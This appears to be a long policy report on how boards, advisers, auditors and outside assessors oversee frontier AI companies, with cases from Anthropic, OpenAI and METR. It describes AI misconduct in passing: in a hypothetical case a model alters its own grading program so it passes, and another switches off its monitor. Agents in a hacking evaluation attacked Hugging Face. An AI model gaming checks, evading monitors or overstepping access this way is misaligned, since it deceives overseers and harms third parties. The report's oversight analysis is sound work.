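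A count of incidents can be too low if the sample leaves out relevant transcripts, as happened in Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents it used to search quickly missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, which no formula could have revealed because the scan didn't include those transcripts.

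Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is far better evidence than a sample of 1,000, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot.

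### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The closest published model for a standard report is Anthropic's. It started with a pilot in October 2025, which *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic published the first full edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) in February and plans a new one every three to six months.

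The February edition covers Anthropic's models as a whole, including those it runs only internally. It addresses four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. For each, it describes how harm could happen, what the models can do, the safeguards, the overall risk and future plans. It distinguishes between the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already cause and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. This distinction helps directors because a company can add little risk to a situation that is already very dangerous.

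Anthropic's summary table rates each danger. Before August, it rated sabotage "very low but not negligible" and automated research "very low". By August, both were "low". But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says that automated research stayed at "low". Either the blogger made a mistake or Anthropic had changed the rating in between. The August report is 186 pages long, and directors shouldn't have to search it for the previous ratings. One page showing the old and new ratings side by side, with a sentence on each change, would be enough.

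Anthropic's reports cover fairly standard questions, but their measures and dates are less standard. The reports are also voluntary. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic can change the policy behind them at any time, and has promised only to "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive outside reviews.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. All five broadly accepted the level of risk Anthropic reported, and the disagreements were about the evidence. A board that saw only the ratings would therefore have learned little.

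In the first review, METR argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely because the model's abilities were limited, but became slightly less confident in the conclusion. It also recommended that Anthropic track incidents. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

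The next review covered a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the company changed after the first.

METR disagreed most strongly with the February report's section on automated research. Besides its broader objections to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It said it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also asked Anthropic to publish evidence that was more of a leading indicator of AI progress, and expected the company to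 correct the public text.

The two reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the other review, on automated research, METR had 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

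That threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. By then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to monitor its own AI development and make its AI harder to steal. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review in November, saying the threshold already looked crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A board needs to know how close the company is to each threshold as well as its overall risk rating, because a "low" rating doesn't show whether promised safeguards are due.

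The review appeared 113 days after 15 July, the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. Fixed reporting dates make it easier to compare quarters, but a board should also get an updated page before any major decision.

### Measures that companies rate themselves

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that standard methods are lacking and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

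Other measures of the same company differ widely. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR estimated that the models' own progress had sped up only about twofold. These figures don't contradict each other, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

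For a board, the rate of improvement is probably the best of the three measures, because it is closest to the danger the threshold describes. The automation index could serve as an earlier warning if the company keeps its method fixed. The reported rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is alarming even if the true figure in August was 15%. An outside assessor could rate a random 100 of the same tasks and report how often its ratings differ from the company's.

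### Objections to standard measures

A report that marks every risk green can make directors stop asking questions. BP's managers took reassurance from injury rates, which measured the wrong danger. Leading indicators of process safety would have been a better remedy than no indicators. It would also help to leave one row of the report blank each quarter for the safety team to fill with whatever worries it most, without the chief executive's approval.

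Another objection is Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If an executive's bonus depends on having few near misses, staff will report few. The board can keep these measures out of pay decisions and compare rows that are hard to fake together. Near misses are easy to hide, but much harder when the access log and an assessor's random checks also show them. The measures can still be gamed, especially if the same executive controls all the sources.

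Standard measures also become outdated quickly. By August, models scored so close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer distinguish them. A threshold defined by such a test gives no further warning. The petroleum standard got its second edition six years after the first, which in AI would be several generations of models too late. A board could set each measure to expire after one year and run its replacement alongside it for two quarters. This takes some extra work but keeps new results comparable with old ones.

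David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the culture of AI companies. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game rules will always find a way. They are right that no reporting form can make engineers care about a skipped test. But a form can help directors, who mostly see a company's culture through the executives who shaped it, because a sudden fall in reported dissents or near misses gives them a reason to talk to everyone else.

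## Technical advisers and internal auditors who answer to the board

A director who asks why near misses fell sharply in one quarter may hear that engineers retuned the monitor to stop false alarms. That could be true, or the retuned monitor could be missing real incidents. A director who spent a career in banking or law can't tell which, and may not know that running the old and new monitors on the same planted incidents would answer the question.

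Sending this director more documents doesn't help much. At three minutes a page, Anthropic's August risk report alone takes over nine hours to read, and the evidence behind it takes much longer. Noticing what a report leaves out is even harder. In the hypothetical restricted project, the directors saw only that programming scores were above target, while a specialist might have asked whether the model had cheated to get them.

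### What an independent technical adviser does

An independent technical adviser is a specialist or small team that the board hires to help it understand and question what management says about the company's models. The adviser does not vote on board decisions or manage staff.

The technical adviser concentrates on the decision the board currently has to make. An expert director may know as much as the adviser but also votes, shares legal responsibility for the board's decisions, and usually has another job. A management consultant works for the executives, who choose the question and may decide whether the board sees the answer. An internal auditor checks whether the company's controls are well designed and work in practice, usually following a plan the board approved months earlier.

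The board's safety committee should choose the adviser, set the fee, and be the only body that can end the contract. A single three-year term, followed by a year in which the adviser can't work for the company, would leave the adviser little to gain from pleasing management.

The adviser would go through the same vetting as a safety liaison and have the same access to restricted projects, including the projects' training records and transcripts. Under RAND's strictest level, the adviser could enter only one top compartment and would rely on the safety liaisons' reports from the other compartments.

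Before a vote, the adviser would send the directors a short note with conclusions, doubts and questions. For the restricted project, it might have contained:

- **Conclusion:** The evidence doesn't support giving all engineers access on Monday. The model altered its grading program in at least nine runs, and nobody has done the sabotage test.
- **Doubt:** The adviser read 200 of 6,000 runs, so there may be many more cases.
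- **Questions for the project's leader:** Why did you postpone the sabotage test? What else could the model alter from an engineer's account?

Management would get two days to correct factual errors in the adviser's draft. If the draft gave the wrong number of runs and the true number was seven, the adviser would correct it. The project's leader could argue in a separate reply that seven runs didn't matter, but the adviser's conclusion would stay the same. Directors should receive both the draft and the final note so they can see what changed.

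The adviser also needs to be able to talk to staff privately, and the company should guarantee this in writing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the rules can be. Three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to its board's safety committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had acted within the norms of the time, and that Balesni had coordinated with board members and senior executives on his work with outside groups. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but a cleared adviser would give a company's staff at least one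 person outside management they could tell about a secret project without breaking the rules.

### Internal audit

Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines internal audit as a function that evaluates how an organisation manages risk, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. A safety team that reports to the chief executive doesn't meet this definition.

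Gomez and colleagues describe three ways for an AI company to staff the function and rate the drawbacks of each:

| Model | Who does the work | Risk to independence | Risk of missing expertise | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Employees under a chief audit executive | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Co-sourced | The same, with outside specialists for some audits | Low | Low | Medium |
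| Outsourced | An outside firm | Low | Medium | High |

They favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in specialists. On security, they argue that employees who already have clearance and work on protected systems can examine very sensitive material without sending it anywhere. In a co-sourced audit, the company could restrict the most secret items to its own auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone, and give the specialists validated answers.

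This argument is sound, but it applies to anyone who works on the company's machines. METR's six staff at Anthropic are outsiders, but the records they read stay on Anthropic's systems. The high security rating for outsourcing is based on the assumption that data leaves the company, which embedding avoids. Specialists who receive only validated answers also have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, as METR did with its checklist in 2025. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so a company may recruit in-house auditors from its own safety team and have them check controls they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period to prevent this.

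Audits can cover a model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit bureau that attackers breached in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched a known vulnerability. In the restricted project, an audit of decision-making might have confirmed that the directors received a report and voted, while an audit of the systems could have found that the access software let engineers use a model with overdue tests.

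Auditors are also slow. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues sets aside 100 days to audit a company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. They estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. An auditor can therefore tell directors whether the testing process is reliable, but will rarely finish in time to advise on a particular model.

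Advisers should copy the rule in auditing standards that ties the level of assurance to the evidence available. An auditor who has seen enough evidence can give "reasonable assurance", while one who couldn't get enough access may give only "limited assurance" and has to explain how the gaps affect the conclusion. A director with no technical training can understand that label and ask who refused the access.

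### What AI companies have in late 2026

More is public about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than about any other board safety committee at an AI lab. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with four directors leading it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. By September, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, was its chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release.

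The committee has used this power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

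Less is known about how the committee learns of problems. In 2024 OpenAI said that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to leadership (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI's 2026 governance framework says that outside experts may assist that group. In these documents, expert advice goes first to leadership, who then brief the committee.

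OpenAI said in 2024 that it would consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a cybersecurity specialist, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official. The newsletter Data Phoenix noted that the group's size and influence were unclear. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract that sets out this support is not public.

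Such staff could have raised questions in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. An adviser with access to the incident tracker could have asked, before the evaluations resumed, why the server had crashed.

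The committee gained a second technical expert on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined it. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and will also observe the commercial company's board without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

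A director may need a technical adviser to read the evidence. If releases come 110 days apart, a director who gives the committee one day a week has about 16 working days between them, less than a sixth of the time Gomez and colleagues set aside for one audit.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, required executives who decided to deploy a model to first send the board the capability report behind the decision, along with internal and external feedback. This gave directors more than a summary, but the policy didn't give them anyone of their own to interpret the report.

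The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks each of six technology companies to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee should receive reports from the teams that run safety controls and from internal and external auditors, and make sure the problems they find get fixed. Reports from auditors would reduce directors' dependence on the chief executive. But the clause on the committee doesn't mention technical skill, staff, or a right to see the material behind a report. Another clause asks for an internal team to check the controls but doesn't require it to be independent of management. The accord also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so directors may be unable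 to compare their company's results with another's.

### Financial experts on audit committees

Directors of American companies had a similar problem with accounts they could not judge. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in complicated partnerships. Its audit committee had expertise, since its chairman was a former professor of accounting at Stanford.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 nevertheless relied partly on experts. It requires listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a "financial expert" and, if not, why not. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition based on accounting experience. After companies objected, it also accepted people who had supervised those who prepare accounts, so many former chief executives qualified.

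Expertise on the audit committee seems to matter. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but not when the member was another kind of financial expert. The price rise reflects what investors expected, not whether the accounts improved. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2014) found fewer irregularities and other signs that managers had manipulated earnings where the audit committee had both financial expertise and high status relative to the company's top managers. Neither study assigned experts at random, so well-run companies may have chosen better directors.

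An AI company should therefore define expertise as experience of training or testing large models. Having run a technology company shouldn't be enough. The finding about status is less encouraging for advisers, who have no vote and will rarely be as prominent as the chief executive. Requiring directors to answer the adviser's note in writing would make up for some of that lack of status.

Sarbanes-Oxley also lets an audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay them whatever the committee considers appropriate. An AI company could give its safety committee the same right by changing one paragraph of the committee's charter.

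### Review boards at nuclear operators

American nuclear operators have used independent review boards for decades. An industry standard from 1976 called for at least five members, with only a minority from the plant's operating staff, and at least two meetings a year. Members read about incidents, violations and proposed changes. Many come from other companies, so they can notice when a plant's staff have begun to accept something that would alarm people elsewhere.

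But these boards usually report to the operator's senior nuclear managers, not to its directors. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had such a board while acid was corroding the lid of its reactor. Outsiders who visit a few times a year and hear mostly from managers can easily miss what the managers have missed, which is a reason to give a technical adviser at an AI lab continuous access.

California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant has an additional safety committee with three members. Under a 1988 legal settlement, the governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's energy commission each appoint one. The members inspect the plant and its records, hold public meetings, and publish a yearly report with recommendations, and the operator replies to them. Electricity customers pay the costs. The committee can't give the operator orders, and serious accidents are too rare to show whether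 it has prevented any. The arrangement does show that a company can keep operating a sensitive site while people it didn't choose look through its records.

### A danger that the board prefers not to record

Suppose the adviser concludes that a model switches off its monitor when it predicts it will fail a task. The chair asks to hear about this by phone, with nothing in writing, because a written warning could count against the company in court after an accident.

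The adviser's contract should require a written note from the adviser before every board vote on a model. The minutes would record that directors received the note, what they decided and, if they rejected the advice, why. The company would also enter the note's hash in its tamper-evident log.

A board could get around this by having the company's lawyers commission the adviser's work. The company might then claim legal privilege over the note, and Anthropic's terms already deny METR access to privileged material. The safety committee should therefore hire the adviser directly and ask the lawyers for legal advice separately.

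Keeping no record is also risky for the directors. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million.

A drawback of the rule is that an adviser who expects a court to read every note will write more cautiously and may leave out a useful hunch. Directors and the adviser should be free to discuss hunches without taking minutes, as long as the final conclusions are in writing.

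### A board too close to the chief executive

These rules depend on directors wanting the information. A board that admires its chief executive may hire an adviser who never disagrees, or hire a good one and never consult them.

OpenAI's board shows how such closeness can arise without bad faith. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. Two directors who joined both boards that summer ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had promised that by late October it would add a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano appears to be that director.

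Giving the adviser a fixed slot at every committee meeting, with no executives in the room, would help a timid board because no director would have to risk offending the chief executive by asking for a private session. The adviser should choose the subject. The slot wouldn't help if the board had picked an adviser who wouldn't challenge executives, so someone else may need to make the appointment, as at Diablo Canyon.

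According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's restructuring agreements already entitle California's attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the attorney general is now suing OpenAI, so the company's staff would probably treat any expert he sent as a witness for the other side. Staff would be more likely to say what they think to an adviser appointed before anything has gone wrong, by someone with no case against the company.

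## What makes access guaranteed

An AI company that hires a technical adviser or admits an outside assessor can usually change its mind later. It may let the contract lapse, or leave a request for records unanswered for months. Five questions show whether access is guaranteed, meaning that the company can't refuse, delay or narrow it at will without a known consequence:

1. Who can refuse access?
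2. Who can delay it?
3. Who decides what it covers?
4. What follows a refusal?
5. Who learns of the refusal?

In the hypothetical restricted project, the outside assessor's contract covered only models meant for public release, so the company kept the assessor away from this model without refusing any request.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI give OpenAI most of the control but let Apollo tell the public what it couldn't check. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold material on several grounds and in many cases also approves each member of an assessor's team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

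### From permission to technical enforcement

Access can rest on a private permission, a published promise, a contract, a statute, or software that enforces a rule automatically. Each leaves the company less freedom than the one before, provided it is enforced.

| Basis | Who can refuse | Who can delay | Who decides scope | What follows a refusal | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The company | The company | The company | Nothing | Only the overseer |
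| Published promise | The company | The company | The company | Criticism | Anyone who compares the promise with the result |
| Contract | The company, on agreed grounds | Either side, within agreed dates | Both sides, in advance | Whatever the contract provides | The assessor, and the public if the contract allows |
| Statute | Nobody, apart from legal exceptions | The company, by going to court | Lawmakers or a regulator | A fine or an order, if the regulator acts | The regulator, and sometimes the public |
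| Technical enforcement | Whoever controls the software | The same people | Whoever wrote the rule | The activity stops | Everyone who receives the alert |

Sam Altman publicly pledged "employee-like access." thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its November assessments as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. An assessor who expected more access probably had no legal claim, but because the pledge was public, outsiders could at least compare it with the assessments.

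Technical enforcement is strong but covers only some kinds of access. Software can keep a model switched off until an overseer confirms that the safety records have arrived, but it can't make an engineer speak frankly. An administrator could also rewrite the software's rule unless someone outside the company has to approve the change too.

### When a contract is stronger than a statute

Suppose a statute requires access and sets a $1 million fine for refusing it, but the regulator has so few staff that it punishes only one refusal in fifty and keeps the rest confidential. A refusal then costs the company $20,000 on average, and the public rarely hears of one.

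Suppose a contract imposes no fine but requires the assessor to publish every refusal within a week. A notice might read: "The company refused request 14, for monitoring records, on security grounds. We therefore can't confirm that its monitors work." Customers, directors and legislators would see every notice, so most large companies would probably think harder before refusing under the contract than under the statute.

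The contract has to *require* publication for this to work. Apollo may tell its readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something in a formal statement, but an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason not to do so. The contract's terms should be public too. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers who share non-public information usually do so under custom contracts that outsiders rarely see.

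Contracts also end, and the company that most needs oversight may never sign one. A statute can bind that company, so the best arrangement would combine a legal duty to give access with automatic publication of any refusal.

### Does voluntary access fail when overseers need it most?

The main argument against relying on voluntary access has three premises:

1. Access costs a company little while assessors find only mild problems.
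2. The cost rises with the gravity of what they find.
3. A company that is free to withdraw access will do so once keeping it costs more than ending it.

If all three hold, the company will withdraw access at the worst moment.

Premise 1 is mostly right, although vetting assessors and answering their questions takes time even when they find nothing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's worst known incident, the company let METR and Redwood in. This counts less against the argument as a whole than it seems to, because the attack was already public and letting them in revealed less than it would have if nobody had known.

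Premise 2 holds for findings that could delay a product or support a lawsuit, but other grave findings may do a company less harm. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted with Dario Amodei's calls to slow down. The contrast was awkward for Anthropic, but investors may like fast progress, and Amodei could cite the finding as a reason for everyone to slow down. Proof that a company's main product deceives its customers would have neither benefit.

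Premise 3 is too strong. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Executives may also keep access open because they believe in it, or because their staff would object if they ended it. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of a petition for slower AI development. And a company rarely has to withdraw access outright, because it can answer requests slowly or interpret the scope of access narrowly.

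So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that voluntary access is least dependable when findings are grave. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are too new to have tested this properly.

One reply is that an open withdrawal is itself a warning, so overseers still learn something. How much they learn depends on how often companies withdraw for innocent reasons. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a grave finding in any year. A company with a grave finding ends access 80% of the time, and a company without one ends it 4% of the time, perhaps over a security scare or a budget. After a withdrawal, the chance that there was a grave finding is:

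(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.51

The withdrawal has raised the chance of a grave finding from 5% to 51%, which should alarm any director or regulator. But if companies without a grave finding ended access 20% of the time, the chance would rise to only 17%. The reply therefore works when innocent withdrawals are rare and everyone can see that access has ended. It doesn't help when a company keeps access open but answers more slowly, and nobody can learn what the danger is from even a clear warning.

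### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A company can open every file it promised and still leave an assessor poorly informed if its staff are afraid to talk. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who later wrote to its board's safety committee. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, on which Balesni also worked.

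OpenAI said the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, Financial Express reports. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

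Korbak and Balesni both link their firings to their contact with outside groups. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI objected that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

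Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the three researchers' letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. This is compatible with parts of both accounts, because someone whose job is to talk to an assessor can still share too much. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep employment matters private, but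 its silence stops anyone from testing its claim.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit assessors' access. About six weeks later, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, though METR got less than it had proposed. No public evidence connects this shortfall to the dismissals.

The effect on remaining staff may matter more. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness. But being unsure which rule the three broke is enough to make employees more cautious, whether or not they think the dismissals were unfair.

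Koch (2026) goes further, arguing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he tends to see such disputes from the employee's side. But OpenAI did investigate, judge and punish the people who had dealt with its own investigators.

### Rules for staff who talk to assessors

Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation in real time, but OpenAI says the policies were clear. Written rules would make such disagreements much less likely. The three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which Mowshowitz calls a key early test.

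Such rules could be short:

- Staff may always tell a cleared assessor about test results, incidents, skipped checks and their own doubts, if these concern the project under assessment.
- Staff need a named person's approval before they share architecture or training methods. If there is no answer within two working days, the request goes to someone outside the project.
- Staff may never share customer data, passwords or model weights.
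- Messages to assessors go through a company system, so nobody has a reason to search a personal phone. Managers can read these messages only as part of a recorded investigation.
- New restrictions don't apply to earlier conversations.
- A company that wants to dismiss an assessor's contact over something they shared must give the reason in writing, and someone outside management must review it.

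Under these rules, Korbak's case would depend on what he shared and whether he had approval. They would also protect OpenAI if he did break a rule, because the company could show the reviewer the evidence without publishing it. The rules would not have settled Wang's case, which concerned an email account.

The rules should also cover reorganisations, because an assessor can lose every contact at a company in one afternoon. The company should have to name replacements within a week. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the team as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, though it notes that the timing, after the Hugging Face attack, doesn't prove a connection.

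### What binds companies in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission an enforceable power of access. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company complies, if the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. Each request sets a deadline, and a company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

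The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026. The power is much weaker for models that a company uses only internally, and confidentiality rules mean the public may not hear of a refusal.

In the United States, the main proposals rely on independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, introduced the idea in June 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large labs for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405, which establishes a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Licensing and registration determine who may audit, but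 access is guaranteed only if the law also requires companies to admit the auditor and specifies what happens if they don't.

The FRONTIER Act would bring these organisations into federal law, but Congress has not passed it, so it does not yet give overseers any access. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and Fathom helped to draft it. OpenAI's head of global affairs told reporters that he had met one of the sponsors to support the provision on verification organisations.

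The White House accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Each company can therefore choose the auditor, set the scope and end the arrangement. The accord has still had some effect. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. In the table's terms, the accord is a published promise, but six companies made it together, so abandoning it would be somewhat more embarrassing than abandoning a promise made alone.

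### The four AI Assurance Levels

Guaranteed access is of little use if it is shallow. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make evaluators' new access produce useful results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor can judge | Status in January 2026 |
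|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider and deeper, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
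| AAL-4 | Deep enough to expose a company that sets out to deceive | Whether significant deception has occurred | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. METR's terms at Anthropic are probably closer to AAL-2 than Apollo's at OpenAI, because Apollo is examining four claims and has to rely on OpenAI to select its interviewees. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work if companies adopted its advice, but the levels are useful whoever does the audits.

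The levels measure the depth of access, and the five questions measure how well it is guaranteed. A company could grant AAL-2 access for four months and then end it without explanation, while a regulator with an unbreakable right to AAL-1 access could still fail to detect that a company is lying.

The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. A company could then face a consequence for refusing access without anyone having to accuse it. For example, if an auditor's approval of a monitoring system were valid only while the auditor could retest it each month, a company that blocked the retest would lose the approval.

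### Public notice, a referee or a halt

Suppose an assessor asks for transcripts that would show whether a model tries to switch off its monitor. The company refuses because the transcripts would reveal a training method.

The easiest remedy is a public notice that names the category of material refused and the conclusion it affects. Tom's Guide points out that evaluators must be able to explain what they couldn't check. A notice takes a day to write and doesn't reveal the method. But it works only if the company cares about its reputation, and readers will stop paying attention if every report has a dozen notices.

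A neutral referee could find out whether the security claim is true. Before the assessment starts, both sides would choose the referee, perhaps a cleared engineer who has no other business with either side. The referee would read the transcripts and could order a compromise, such as letting the assessor read them in a secure room and take out only approved excerpts. Settling genuine security claims this way would also make the remaining refusals stronger evidence of a grave finding. In the earlier calculation, reducing innocent withdrawals from 20% to 4% raised the chance of a grave finding, given a withdrawal, from 17% to 51%.

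The company would have to trust one more person with its secrets, and the referee would have to work quickly, because a dispute lasting ten working days would take about 12% of Apollo's four months. OpenAI has included dispute resolution in its protocols for embedded assessments, yet in December it argued with Apollo on social media about the scope.

If a company withheld evidence about an activity, a halt would stop that activity until the company provided the evidence. The more valuable the activity, the more the company would lose by refusing. This counters the incentive to withdraw access when the stakes rise, which a fixed fine can't do once the activity is worth more than the fine.

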